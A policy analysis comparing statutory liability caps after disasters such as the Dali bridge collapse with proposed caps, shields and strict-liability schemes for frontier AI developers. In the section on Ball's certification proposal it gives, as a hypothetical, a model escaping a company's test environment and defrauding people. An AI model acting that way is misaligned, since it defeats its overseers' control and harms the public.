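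The container ship Dali lost power on 26 March 2024 while leaving the port of Baltimore. It struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge, which collapsed, killing six construction workers and blocking the harbour. Six days later the ship's owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, asked a federal court to limit their liability, S&P Global (2024) reported. The companies relied on the 1851 Act, as Transocean had, and put the limit at about $43.7 million, the estimated value of the damaged ship.

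The companies had far more insurance than the liability limit they were seeking. The ship's insurer belonged to the International Group of P&I Clubs, the mutual associations that insure most of the world's ocean-going ships. The group and its reinsurers, which insure the insurers, could pay up to $3.1 billion for one accident, about 70 times that limit. Shipowners had still bought cover for a catastrophe despite the low statutory limit.

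The bridge's own insurer made the first large payment, giving Maryland the full $350 million of its policy in May 2024. That October the ship's owner and manager agreed to pay the federal government $102 million for its clean-up work (Insurance Business, *Baltimore bridge loss balloons to $2.8 billion as it rewrites marine record*), which alone was more than twice the limit.

Maryland's claim was due for trial on 1 June 2026, but the state announced a provisional agreement in April and completed a $2.25 billion settlement on 12 May. The state examined the companies' resources and insurance limits and concluded that it had obtained as much as it could, according to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026). The amount therefore depended on what the companies and their insurers could pay. The court never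 ruled on whether the 1851 limit applied.

The two companies had good reason to avoid such a ruling. Transocean had lost the same limit over faults traced to its management, and federal prosecutors were preparing to argue that the crew were not solely to blame for the problems on the Dali. Accident investigators had traced the first blackout to a loose wire. In May 2026 prosecutors charged Synergy and one of its technical superintendents. They alleged that the ship blacked out a second time, just before the collision, because it was using a pump without a backup to fuel two of its generators, according to The Maritime Executive's *Criminal Charges Revealed for Chief Engineer of Containership Dali*. If a court found that Synergy's managers ashore had known about the pump, it could have refused to limit Synergy's liability. The effect on Grace Ocean is less clear, because it was a separate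 company. None of the civil settlements includes an admission of wrongdoing.

#### Who went unpaid

The settlements did not cover a large part of the loss. Container News' *Dali owners settle USD 2.25 billion Maryland claim* reported that the Justice Department put the economic loss at $5 billion or more, and that the International Group put the insured loss at $2.8 billion or more. Replacing the bridge accounted for close to 90% of the insured loss.

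On 25 August 2026 Judge James Bredar dismissed most of the remaining claims for lost income. He applied *Robins Dry Dock*, the rule against claims for purely financial loss, which was also an obstacle for many Gulf businesses. The Maritime Executive's *Judge Dismisses Most of Remaining Dali Civil Damage Claims* lists the claimants who lost, including out-of-work dockworkers, a sugar refiner and a shipping company whose vessels could not reach their berth.

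Limits on the kinds of loss that count can matter as much to some victims as a cap on the total. The Oil Pollution Act lets people recover income lost because of an oil spill even if their own property wasn't damaged. No such statute covered the Baltimore bridge collapse, so a dockworker who lost only wages when the port closed would have recovered nothing, even if a court had thrown out the 1851 limit.

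The ruling affected few cases, because all but 10 of the 54 claims had already been settled or withdrawn. All of the death and injury claims had settled. Simpson (2026), in *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy*, reported that the city could still sue over a damaged water main and the county over its waterways and shoreline, and that four claims for damaged cargo survived.

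Several disputes remained open late in 2026. Maryland intended to sue the shipbuilder, Hyundai Heavy Industries, which accident investigators had also blamed. Grace Ocean and Synergy had sued Hyundai themselves, lost before a federal judge in Pennsylvania, and appealed in October, according to Law360's *Shipbuilder Must Face Bridge Wreck Suit In US, 3rd Circ. Told*. The two companies could also get back part of the $2.25 billion under their deal with Maryland, WCBM reported in *Dali companies could get money back under $2.25B MD settlement* (2026). Prosecutors had proposed October 2027 for Synergy's criminal trial.

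#### The insurers after the settlement

The accident was the largest single loss that marine liability insurers had ever faced. They first set aside $1.5 billion, and the final figure was nearly twice that. According to Rosanes, in *MV Dali pushes P&I market into uncharted overspill territory*, the claim used up the International Group's ordinary reinsurance and reached an emergency layer that the group had never needed. One reinsurer refused to pay $180 million, so the clubs covered it from their reserves until the reinsurer agreed to pay.

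Much like offshore insurers after the Deepwater Horizon, these insurers raised prices but did not withdraw. The reinsurance charge for container ships rose by 15%. The International Group raised its maximum cover to $3.35 billion in February 2026, but reinsurers had agreed to that year's cover while they still expected the accident to cost about $1.5 billion. The price of the highest layers for 2027 was still uncertain when Rosanes wrote. *The Baltimore Bridge settlement*, an analysis by the reinsurance broker Howden Re, found that the statutory limit had not constrained the settlement and that insurers were still offering more marine and energy cover than customers wanted. Prices in parts of that market fell by 15% to 20% in April 2026.

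This settlement is stronger evidence than the Gulf spill about whether insurers need a cap, because insurance paid for most of it. It shows that a liability market can survive a loss about 64 times the statutory limit. But shipping insurers can spread one owner's accident across most of the world's merchant fleet, an advantage that few dangerous industries share.

### The cases side by side

| Disaster | Limit | Loss | Who paid | What happened to the limit |
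|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | $560 million | About $71 million | Private insurers | The loss never reached it |
| Erika, 1999 | €12.8 million for the owner; €185 million with the fund | About €200 million in court awards | Total, the owner's insurer and the fund | French courts removed a charterer's protection |
| Prestige, 2002 | €22.8 million for the owner; €171.5 million with the fund | More than €1.4 billion | Largely the Spanish state | Spanish courts broke it, but Spain struggled to collect |
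| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | $75 million for damages | About $65 billion in costs to BP | BP, with tax relief | BP waived it |
| Fukushima, 2011 | None | ¥11.7 trillion in compensation so far | TEPCO, using money from the state | There was no cap, and public money took over |
| Baltimore bridge, 2024 | $43.7 million sought | $5 billion or more | Insurers paid about $2.8 billion | The owner and manager settled before a ruling |

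The losses in the table are not strictly comparable, since some are court awards and others are payments or estimates of economic harm, but the differences are large enough that this hardly affects the pattern. Once a loss went far beyond the limit, the amount victims received depended mainly on whether a company, insurer or government could pay. BP and Total were rich, the Dali had $3.1 billion of insurance, and Japan's government could borrow. The owner of the Prestige had almost nothing, so breaking its cap achieved little.

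The caps also differed in how easily a court could set them aside. The American rules on oil spills and ships contain exceptions for faults that investigators often find after a serious accident. The tanker treaty lifts the cap only for recklessness, but courts in France and Spain found it. Price-Anderson has no exception for bad conduct, and it is the only scheme in the table that no large loss has tested. The failure of the other caps is weak evidence that Price-Anderson's would fail, because a court would have far less room to lift it. Congress, however, could still change the law or vote more money.

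### What famous disasters leave out

These six cases cannot show how often caps hold, because they were chosen for the table for their size and notoriety. When losses are large, claimants have more reason to fight a limit and governments have more reason to intervene. When a cap works, the dispute tends to end quietly, often before anyone files a lawsuit.

Suppose 100 accidents cause losses above the legal limit, and the cap holds in 80 and fails in 20. If the news covers every failure but only one in ten successes, the public hears of 20 failures and 8 successes. Caps would then seem to fail 71% of the time, when the true rate is 20%.

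The Coast Guard's list of 80 vessel spills that cost more than the owner's limit is the closest thing to a full count. Some of the Fund's payments on those spills reimbursed shipowners who had spent more than their limits, which means those owners had kept their caps. Few people outside the industry have heard of their accidents. The international tanker fund has dealt with more than 150 spills, and very few, including those of the Erika and the Prestige, led to years of argument over who had lost the treaty's protection.

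Shipowners still ask for the 1851 limit after accidents that attract much less attention than the Baltimore bridge collapse. In November 2026 the tanker Atlantic Asphalt hit a docked river cruise ship, and within days the tanker's owners were trying to limit their liability (The Maritime Executive, *Judge Denies Release of Tanker as Owners Seek to Limit Liabilities*, 2026). To learn how often the limit holds, researchers would have to collect all such petitions and track each one to its outcome.

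A cap can reduce what a company pays even when the payment exceeds the cap. A claimant who thinks there is a 30% chance that a court will uphold a $1 million limit on a $10 million loss should expect to win 0.3 × $1 million + 0.7 × $10 million, or $7.3 million, and may settle for about that much. The cap would have saved the company about $2.7 million, but the case would look like another failed cap because the records would show a payment of more than seven times the limit.

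## What limits on liability have been proposed for frontier AI developers?

Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and include companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In the United States, what they owe after an accident depends mostly on state law about negligence and defective products. The main proposals to limit that liability are caps and shields. A cap, proposed by the researcher Cristian Trout, limits the amount a developer owes. A shield, proposed in an Illinois bill and in a paper by the policy researcher Dean Ball, frees a developer from a whole class of claims if it meets certain conditions. If a model did $10 billion of harm, victims would share $1 billion from the developer under a $1 billion cap and receive nothing from it under a shield.

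### A cap modelled on nuclear power

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes capping AI developers' liability under a scheme that borrows from the Price-Anderson Act on nuclear accidents. The scheme would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A legislature might define them by the amount of damage, the technical failure, the type of threat or what the model harmed, such as a power grid. The developer alone would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. It could still argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the loss or failed to limit it.

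Each part of the scheme makes up for a weakness in another. Strict liability achieves little if the developer cannot pay, so Trout would make insurance compulsory. Insurers would charge prohibitive premiums for an unlimited risk, so Trout adds the cap. Trout responds to the usual objection that a cap makes companies less careful by arguing that a cap well above what a company can pay, backed by insurance, puts more money at stake than before.

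The scheme caps the developer's liability and protects everyone else who handles the model from liability. Making the developer exclusively liable also makes the insurance easier to supply, because insurers can commit all their capacity to the developer's policy. Otherwise, every business that used a model might need cover against the same disaster, and one accident could produce claims under hundreds of policies.

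*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) gives a further reason for strict liability. Courts usually judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. If one insurer covered every frontier developer, it would have an incentive to keep the industry's standards low, because higher standards would make its customers easier to sue. Under strict liability, the insurer would pay for an accident whatever the industry's standards were, so it could save money only by preventing accidents.

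Trout mentions $200 billion as a possible level for the cap. He thinks liability beyond that would make companies do less AI development but would not make them more careful. He offers no measurements to support the figure, and it may already be too low for his argument, which requires a cap well above what developers can pay. In May 2026 Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reported that Anthropic was about to raise money at a valuation of $900 billion. No company can turn its whole market value into cash, especially after a catastrophe, but a $200 billion cap might well reduce what a developer of that size paid.

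By 2025 Trout had found little evidence that the largest developers were judgment-proof, at least for losses small enough for private insurers to cover. His case for compulsory insurance now depends more on competition. Developers are competing for market share, and a company that pays for safety research also helps its rivals. The companies that most underestimate the danger are also likely to outcompete the others, because they spend the least on avoiding it. Insurance premiums would make them pay for the risk before an accident, whatever they believed about it.

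### What insurers cover and exclude

The scheme depends on somebody selling the insurance. In late 2025, according to Trout, a developer's existing policies might pay for some harm from AI:

- technology errors and omissions cover, if a carelessly built AI agent gave wrong information, introduced a bug or made an unauthorised transaction;
- general liability cover, if a model built into a physical product injured someone or damaged property;
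- cyber cover, in unusual cases, if a model created a security hole or made a data breach worse.

Very few of these policies mentioned AI. Brokers still expected them to cover most of the losses seen so far, such as those from false statements and copyright violations, and courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour. Insurers were responding by adding explicit exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, was preparing to release generative AI exclusions for general liability policies.

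Insurance against catastrophes hardly existed. Trout thought existing policies almost certainly excluded war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for a single error, however many people sue. In Trout's example, a data breach affects 100,000 customers and leads to 50 lawsuits, but the policy pays at most $5 million in total, or $50 per customer before legal costs.

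#### What a catastrophe policy might cost

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company and had spoken to other insurers, expected that a few specialist insurers would sell catastrophe cover if the law required it. For a policy of up to a few hundred million dollars, they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit each year, or $18 million to $30 million for a $300 million policy. The average nuclear site's premium is about 0.3% of the limit, so AI cover would cost at least 20 times as much per dollar insured. Trout thought insurers would probably refuse to sell policies above about $500 million.

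Trout wants each of the few developers at the frontier to carry at least $2 billion of insurance, without the usual exclusions. Since the market would not supply this on its own, he suggests that the government encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make existing insurers cover them jointly if they don't. He would also bar developers from using captive insurers, such as BP's Jupiter, because a subsidiary has little reason to challenge its parent's safety decisions. A weaker law might require $100 million of coverage from a much larger group of companies and let insurers keep their exclusions. Insurers would readily sell such policies, but Trout expects this coverage to do little to prevent a catastrophe.

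Even $2 billion is only 1% of a $200 billion cap. Trout estimates that the most private insurance any company can get, across all its policies, is under $20 billion, or less than 10% of that cap. For damages above the insured amount, victims would depend on the developer's own money or on a government guarantee, which Trout also envisages. The insurance would therefore be more useful for giving an outsider a reason to inspect developers than for covering the worst accidents.

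An inspector also has to know what to look for. Trout's case studies suggest that insurers can price a danger they have identified, such as a reactor accident, even with few past losses to learn from. They did badly with dangers they had not considered, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long business closures of the Covid-19 pandemic. An AI-assisted biological attack is now an identified danger, because governments and developers often discuss it, but insurers could not set a sensible premium for a kind of failure that nobody has imagined.

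### The Illinois bill

The best-known attempt to shield developers was the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. The shield applies to "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled that harm in one of two ways:

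- through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

A developer would not be liable for such harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published two documents. The first is a safety protocol, which the developer must also have followed before releasing the model. The second is a transparency report, published at release, that summarises the developer's risk assessments and what it did about the risks it found.

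These conditions are easy to meet. The protocol must describe the developer's tests and danger thresholds, but the bill sets no minimum standard for either. It must also explain how the developer will monitor a deployed model, but the developer has to follow the protocol only until release, so it would not lose the shield for poor monitoring afterwards unless that amounted to recklessness. A developer could skip both documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially in capability or danger from one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar protocol could instead qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a US federal agency test its models.

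Under the $1 billion threshold, a careless developer whose model did $900 million of damage could owe all of it under ordinary law, but would owe nothing if the damage reached $1.1 billion. In a lawsuit over an accident near the threshold, the developer would have a reason to argue that the damage was larger than the victims claimed. A cap does not create this problem, because liability stops growing at the cap instead of dropping to zero.

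#### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026. Its spokesperson Jamie Radice said the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who testified for the company, warned against a patchwork of state rules. The bill would lapse if Congress passed an overlapping law.

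Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reported that Anthropic opposed the proposed liability shield, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The law professor Anat Lior told Munis that the law does not usually require intent or recklessness to hold companies liable for highly dangerous activities. Another law professor, Gabriel Weil, objected that developers would gain near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for very little.

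In May OpenAI withdrew its support for the shield. Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", according to Miller (2026), in *It's just a bill*, which quotes Transformer's report. She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state and national safety standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence about the shield for approval. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. SB 3444 makes publishing a condition of the shield but does not otherwise require developers to publish anything, so very little of the bill would be left without the shield.

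The Illinois Senate sent SB3444 back to the Assignments committee on 22 May, the last action listed in the General Assembly's official record of the bill (*SB3444*, 2026).

Illinois passed a different bill, SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits begin in 2028. State authorities will enforce the law, and injured people cannot sue under it, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explained before the governor signed. Munis reported that an earlier version would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

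### A shield for certified developers

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a scheme that would require more of participating developers than SB 3444 does. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards. Developers could choose to join one of these bodies, which would audit them every year. Certified developers would be protected from negligence and similar claims over harm caused by other people's misuse of their models.

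The shield would not cover a developer's own conduct. If a model escaped from a company's test environment and began defrauding people, the company could still be liable. A developer would also lose the protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if its certifying body found it had broken the rules.

Ball compares AI with electricity and the telephone. People defrauded over the phone cannot sue the phone company, and a power company is not liable for what criminals do with electricity. Courts normally ask whether a company could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Ball thinks that test fails for a technology that can help with almost any human activity, because almost any misuse is foreseeable. He also expects victims to sue whichever company has the most money. For instance, the Chinese AI agent Manus used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business had caused harm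 with Manus, Ball thinks Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue, however small its part.

The comparison with a phone company is weaker than it looks because a phone company does not help a caller write a fraudulent script, whereas a model may write much of it. A developer can also train its model to refuse dangerous requests, and can monitor for suspicious use if it runs the model itself. Ball lists this monitoring among the safeguards for which only developers could take primary responsibility. Liability for misuse would give them a financial reason to do it well. Under Ball's plan, that reason would have to come mainly from the private auditors.

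To discourage developers from choosing the most lenient auditor, Ball would let the commission revoke a certifying body's licence, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. Ball admits that this is a blunt instrument. Careful developers would lose their protection along with careless ones. If revocation did not apply to harm that had already happened, the victims of the disaster that exposed a lax auditor might still be unable to sue.

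Ball also criticises lawsuits as a way of compensating victims. About half of what defendants pay goes to lawyers and other costs, while the federal scheme for vaccine injuries passes on an estimated 85% to victims. But the vaccine scheme has a fund that pays people who can't sue the manufacturer, and Ball's plan does not. Victims could still sue the customer who misused the model, but a terrorist or fraudster is unlikely to be able to pay.

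Ball is willing to narrow the liability shield. One version would cover only incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Above that, the law could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise, or it could offer no protection. SB 3444 would do the reverse, leaving developers liable for smaller accidents and protecting them from liability for catastrophes. Ball's version makes more sense for safety because developers most need a reason to prevent the largest accidents.

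### Federal proposals

In *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, released on 3 June 2026, OpenAI asks Congress for liability rules that keep developers accountable for severe harms and contain no "blanket safe harbors". This is consistent with what the company told Illinois three weeks earlier. Those rules would still allow a narrower shield, such as Ball's.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that the blueprint includes a sentence on liability but does not define severe harm, identify who could sue or set a standard of care. It also leaves open whether following the federal rules would protect a developer from lawsuits or only count as evidence that it had been careful. Khan considers these gaps serious because the blueprint relies on liability to enforce its other duties. A federal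 agency would test the most capable models before release but could not block them, and a developer could release its model if the agency missed its deadline.

The blueprint's treatment of state law may matter more. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws that regulate "the same frontier safety risks" as the new federal law. Most claims for injury and property damage rest on state law. If Congress wrote the override broadly enough to cover those claims, the provision would shield developers from them even if the statute never used the word "shield." OpenAI's support for accountability suggests that it does not intend this, but Khan expects years of litigation over the phrase "the same frontier safety risks" unless Congress defines it precisely.

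Other federal proposals concern control over models rather than compensation. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that threatened an imminent catastrophe, according to *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* in Transformer. The thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in Anthropic's reported draft bill likewise concern when the government may block a model and do not cap damages.

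### Proposals for more liability

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wants developers to pay for catastrophes whether or not they were careless. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026) introduced the institute's proposal on 24 July. The full text, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), is a model bill that state legislatures can adopt. In Congress, Trahan's CLAIM Act of October 2026 also points towards more liability.

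The ARCH Act would classify the development and release of frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category in which the common law already imposes strict liability. It would apply if a model caused any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months.

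Deaths and injuries could come from one event or add up over a year, so the Act would also cover a model that killed two or three people a week. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted unexpectedly or on its own. The Act would not cap damages. Ordinary law would still apply below the thresholds.

Companies often build on models that others have released. Under the ARCH Act, all the frontier developers that contributed to a model would be jointly and severally liable, as the leaseholders of an offshore well are. A company that published its model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run or modify it, would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes during the next five years. This is a heavy burden for developers of open models, because they cannot recall the weights or watch how people use them.

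Like Trout, Tsalidis concentrates liability on developers. Cloud providers, universities, ordinary users and businesses that only use a model would not be liable under the Act, although they could still be sued under other laws. The Act would also void contracts requiring such businesses to cover a developer's liability, as BP had agreed to cover Transocean's.

The ARCH Act's main weakness is that it does not require insurance. A small developer that built on a larger company's model could cause a catastrophe and go bankrupt. Victims could then pursue the larger company, but only if that company's own work had been a proximate cause of the harm. If the small developer had trained the model alone, victims might have nobody else to pursue.

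#### The same accident under each proposal

Suppose a customer uses a model to make a chemical weapon that does $10 billion of property damage. The developer has enough money to pay, has published all the documents that SB 3444 requires, and holds the certificate that Ball proposes. It was careless, but not grossly negligent or reckless.

| Rule | What the developer would owe |
|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence law | $10 billion, if victims proved carelessness and a court held the developer responsible for the misuse |
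| Trout's scheme with a $200 billion cap | $10 billion, without proof of carelessness |
| SB 3444 | Nothing |
| Ball's full shield | Nothing |
| Ball's shield with no protection above $500 million | The same as under ordinary negligence law |
| ARCH Act | $10 billion, if a court found that the model caused the harm |

For this accident, Trout's scheme and the ARCH Act have almost the same result, although only one has a cap. They would differ only if the damage exceeded $200 billion or the developer could not pay. In the latter case, Trout's compulsory insurance would help.

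### Sharing losses across the industry

Another proposal, from *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025), would apply when a catastrophe cost more than the responsible developer could pay. The other frontier developers would cover the difference, each in proportion to the risk it posed. The proposal is modeled on the American funds that pay customers' claims when an insurance company fails.

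For scale, Friedman cites Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion of damage. If a model did that much harm and its developer could pay only $45 billion, the other developers would owe the remaining $80 billion. A company that accounted for a quarter of their combined risk would pay $20 billion. Friedman hopes that the prospect of such a bill would lead developers to watch one another, share safety tools and agree on common precautions. A statute could exempt such agreements from competition law.

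The formula for measuring risk would be hard to design. Friedman suggests using computing power, model size and revenue from AI. These are easy to measure, but they reflect how large a company is more than how careful it is. A developer that doubled its spending on safety would owe the same amount. The formula would reward care directly only if it included something like the results of independent audits.

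Friedman prefers that other developers pay only after the responsible one has run out of money, which keeps as much of the loss as possible with the company that caused it. But he also considers making them pay once the loss passes a fixed threshold, because bankruptcy might destroy a company close to an important safety discovery, or let a less careful competitor buy its technology. A fixed threshold would cap the responsible company's liability. If it were $45 billion, a developer with $100 billion would pay only $45 billion of the Katrina-sized bill. Friedman suggests treating the other companies' payments as loans that the responsible company would have to repay over time, which would restore some of the incentive to avoid harm that the threshold removed.

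The plan does not change the rules on when a developer is liable. Friedman accepts that it would achieve little if courts rarely held developers liable, so it would have almost no effect under a broad shield like that of SB 3444. The plan could work alongside the ARCH Act, which has no insurance requirement, or above the policies that Trout wants developers to buy.

It would not cover the largest losses Friedman describes. He cites an estimate that the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, about 18 times Anthropic's reported valuation in May 2026. If an AI-assisted attack caused a pandemic on that scale, a handful of developers could not pay for the damage even by selling everything they owned.

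## Which lessons from the oil spill carry over to AI?

The Gulf spill is most useful to AI policy as evidence about who can pay for a large accident. BP could pay, and Anthropic or OpenAI might be able to pay for an accident of the same size, but only if investors were still willing to buy their shares afterwards. The spill is less useful for predicting how courts would treat a liability cap or shield for AI developers. BP would probably have lost its cap because it had broken a detailed safety rule and left physical evidence of the breach, and few such rules exist for AI.

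### Exceptions for fault and broken rules

BP waived its cap before any court had ruled on it, and Judge Barbier later held that a breach of a federal cementing rule could lift the cap. Exceptions don't always defeat a cap, though. A federal appeals court kept a tugboat owner's liability for a spill at $500,000 even though it agreed that the owner had been negligent, according to ELR's *National Shipping Co. of Saudi Arabia v. Moran Trade Corp. of Del* (1997). Ordinary negligence does not lift the cap, and investigators have less reason to look for more serious fault after a small spill.

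Lawyers also disagree about what the exceptions mean. In one case where the U.S. Coast Guard refused to apply a cap, the claimants argued that the government had to prove an exception applied, and that gross negligence required conscious disregard of an apparent risk.

SB 3444, the stalled Illinois bill that would shield AI developers, has quite different conditions:

| What removes the protection | Oil Pollution Act cap | SB 3444 shield |
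|---|---|---|
| Serious fault | Gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Intent or recklessness |
| Breaking a government safety rule | Yes, if the breach proximately caused the spill | No |
| Breaking the company's own safety plan | Not in itself | Yes, if it happened before release |
| Misconduct by contractors | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Failing to report, cooperate or obey orders afterwards | Yes | No |
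| Failing to publish safety documents | No | Yes, with exceptions |

The Illinois bill has no exception for breaking a government safety rule, the exception that would probably have removed BP's liability cap. A company also would not lose the bill's protection through gross negligence that fell short of recklessness. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reported that critics considered the bill unusually permissive, and the comparison with oil supports that view.

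SB 3444 is stricter on one point. A broken rule removes an oil company's liability cap only if the violation led to the spill, whereas a developer that ignored its own protocol before release would lose its liability shield even if the lapse had nothing to do with the harm. But this gives developers a reason to promise very little in their protocols. The text published by the Illinois General Assembly also lets a developer redact its protocol to protect trade secrets or security, so an injured person might not know what the developer had promised until well into a lawsuit.

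A developer might qualify for the shield just by obeying a law that already binds it. The bill treats compliance with another state's "substantially similar" safety framework as compliance with its own terms. California and New York both enacted laws for frontier developers in late 2025, and a court might consider either of them similar enough.

The bill is unclear about models that do harm before release, because both of its main conditions refer to release. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) warn that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, out of sight of regulators.

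#### Proving a breach when there are few rules

If a legislature gave AI developers a liability cap with the same exceptions as the Oil Pollution Act, that cap would probably be harder to break than BP's. A company breaks the cementing rule that mattered at Macondo almost whenever oil escapes through the cement. But a developer can meet its duties under the new state AI laws and still have its model do great harm. Illinois requires large developers to write plans for reducing risk and to pay for yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). Capitol News Illinois describes reporting standards for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, modelled on the California and New York laws.

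Even a clear breach might not be enough to lift the cap. Suppose a developer skips a required test of whether its model can attack power grids, and a criminal then uses the model to black out a city. The victims would have to show that the test would have revealed the danger, that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back, and that the criminal could not have used a rival's model instead. At Macondo, the corresponding question was whether failed cement had let oil into the well.

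The exception for contractors could have the opposite effect. The Oil Pollution Act lifts the cap for wilful misconduct by anyone acting under a contract with the responsible party. Paying customers have contracts with a developer, so if lawmakers copied that wording for AI, victims could argue that a customer's crime had removed the developer's cap. The developer would reply that a customer who broke the terms of use was not acting under the contract. Lawmakers would need to settle this in advance, because deliberate misuse by customers is one of the main dangers from AI.

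Victims can sometimes prove carelessness without pointing to a broken rule. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court held a tugboat owner at fault for having no working radio, although tugs commonly went without one. A radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. They conclude that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, may already influence negligence cases. That would help victims under ordinary law, but a voluntary standard isn't a federal regulation, so breaching it would not lift a cap modelled on the Oil Pollution Act.

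### Could a developer pay as BP did?

BP made $6.1 billion in profit in the first three months of 2010 and expected more than $30 billion in cash from its operations that year, so it could afford its $20 billion promise to claimants. It also wanted to keep operating in the United States and needed the government's goodwill.

The leading AI developers presumably have the same motive but much weaker finances. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, while OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Their revenues are not strictly comparable because the two companies count sales through partners differently. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) described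 Anthropic's result as a return to losses.

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge connected with its financing, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). For anyone with a claim against the company, that loss matters less than its commitment to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion within twelve months.

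Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That is more than BP's total bill of $65 billion. But if Anthropic could not pay for the next year's computing commitments out of revenue, they would use up all but about $11 billion of the money raised. After a disaster, claimants would compete with data centre companies for the same cash.

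OpenAI is more dependent on investors, because it spends about twice what it earns. In November 2026 it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off any stock market listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). BP could pay for the clean-up from its daily oil sales, but OpenAI would have to persuade someone to lend it the money or buy its shares while the damage was still in the news.

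Trout and Friedman disagree less than they seem to about whether developers are judgment-proof. Trout considers losses under $20 billion, which private insurers could cover, while Friedman is concerned with true catastrophes. A loss as large as BP's falls between the two, and whether a developer could cover it would depend largely on the developer's share price.

#### What the shares would be worth afterwards

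Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November 2026, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which valued it at roughly $1.74 trillion. The table compares BP's $65 billion bill and Hurricane Katrina's estimated $125 billion cost with what Anthropic would be worth after falls of different sizes.

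| Fall in the share price | Value of the company | $65 billion as a share of it | $125 billion as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.74 trillion | 4% | 7% |
| 50% | $870 billion | 7% | 14% |
| 90% | $174 billion | 37% | 72% |
| 99% | $17 billion | More than the whole | More than the whole |

BP's shares lost more than half their value in the weeks after the rig sank. If Anthropic's shares fell no further than that, the company could probably raise $65 billion by selling new ones. If they fell by 90%, investors would have to put in more than a third of what they thought the company was worth to raise the same sum, and most of that money would go straight to claimants.

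There is good reason to expect an AI developer's shares to fall more steeply than BP's did. Macondo was not yet producing oil for sale, and BP's other fields kept earning money. A developer sells access to a small family of closely related models, and the one that caused the disaster might be its main product. A government might order the model offline, or customers might leave. The model might then be worth very little to a buyer, whereas BP could sell oilfields that had nothing to do with the accident. But if a criminal had misused the model and customers still found it indispensable, the shares might recover quickly. No frontier developer has yet caused a disaster on this scale, so nobody can say which outcome is more likely.

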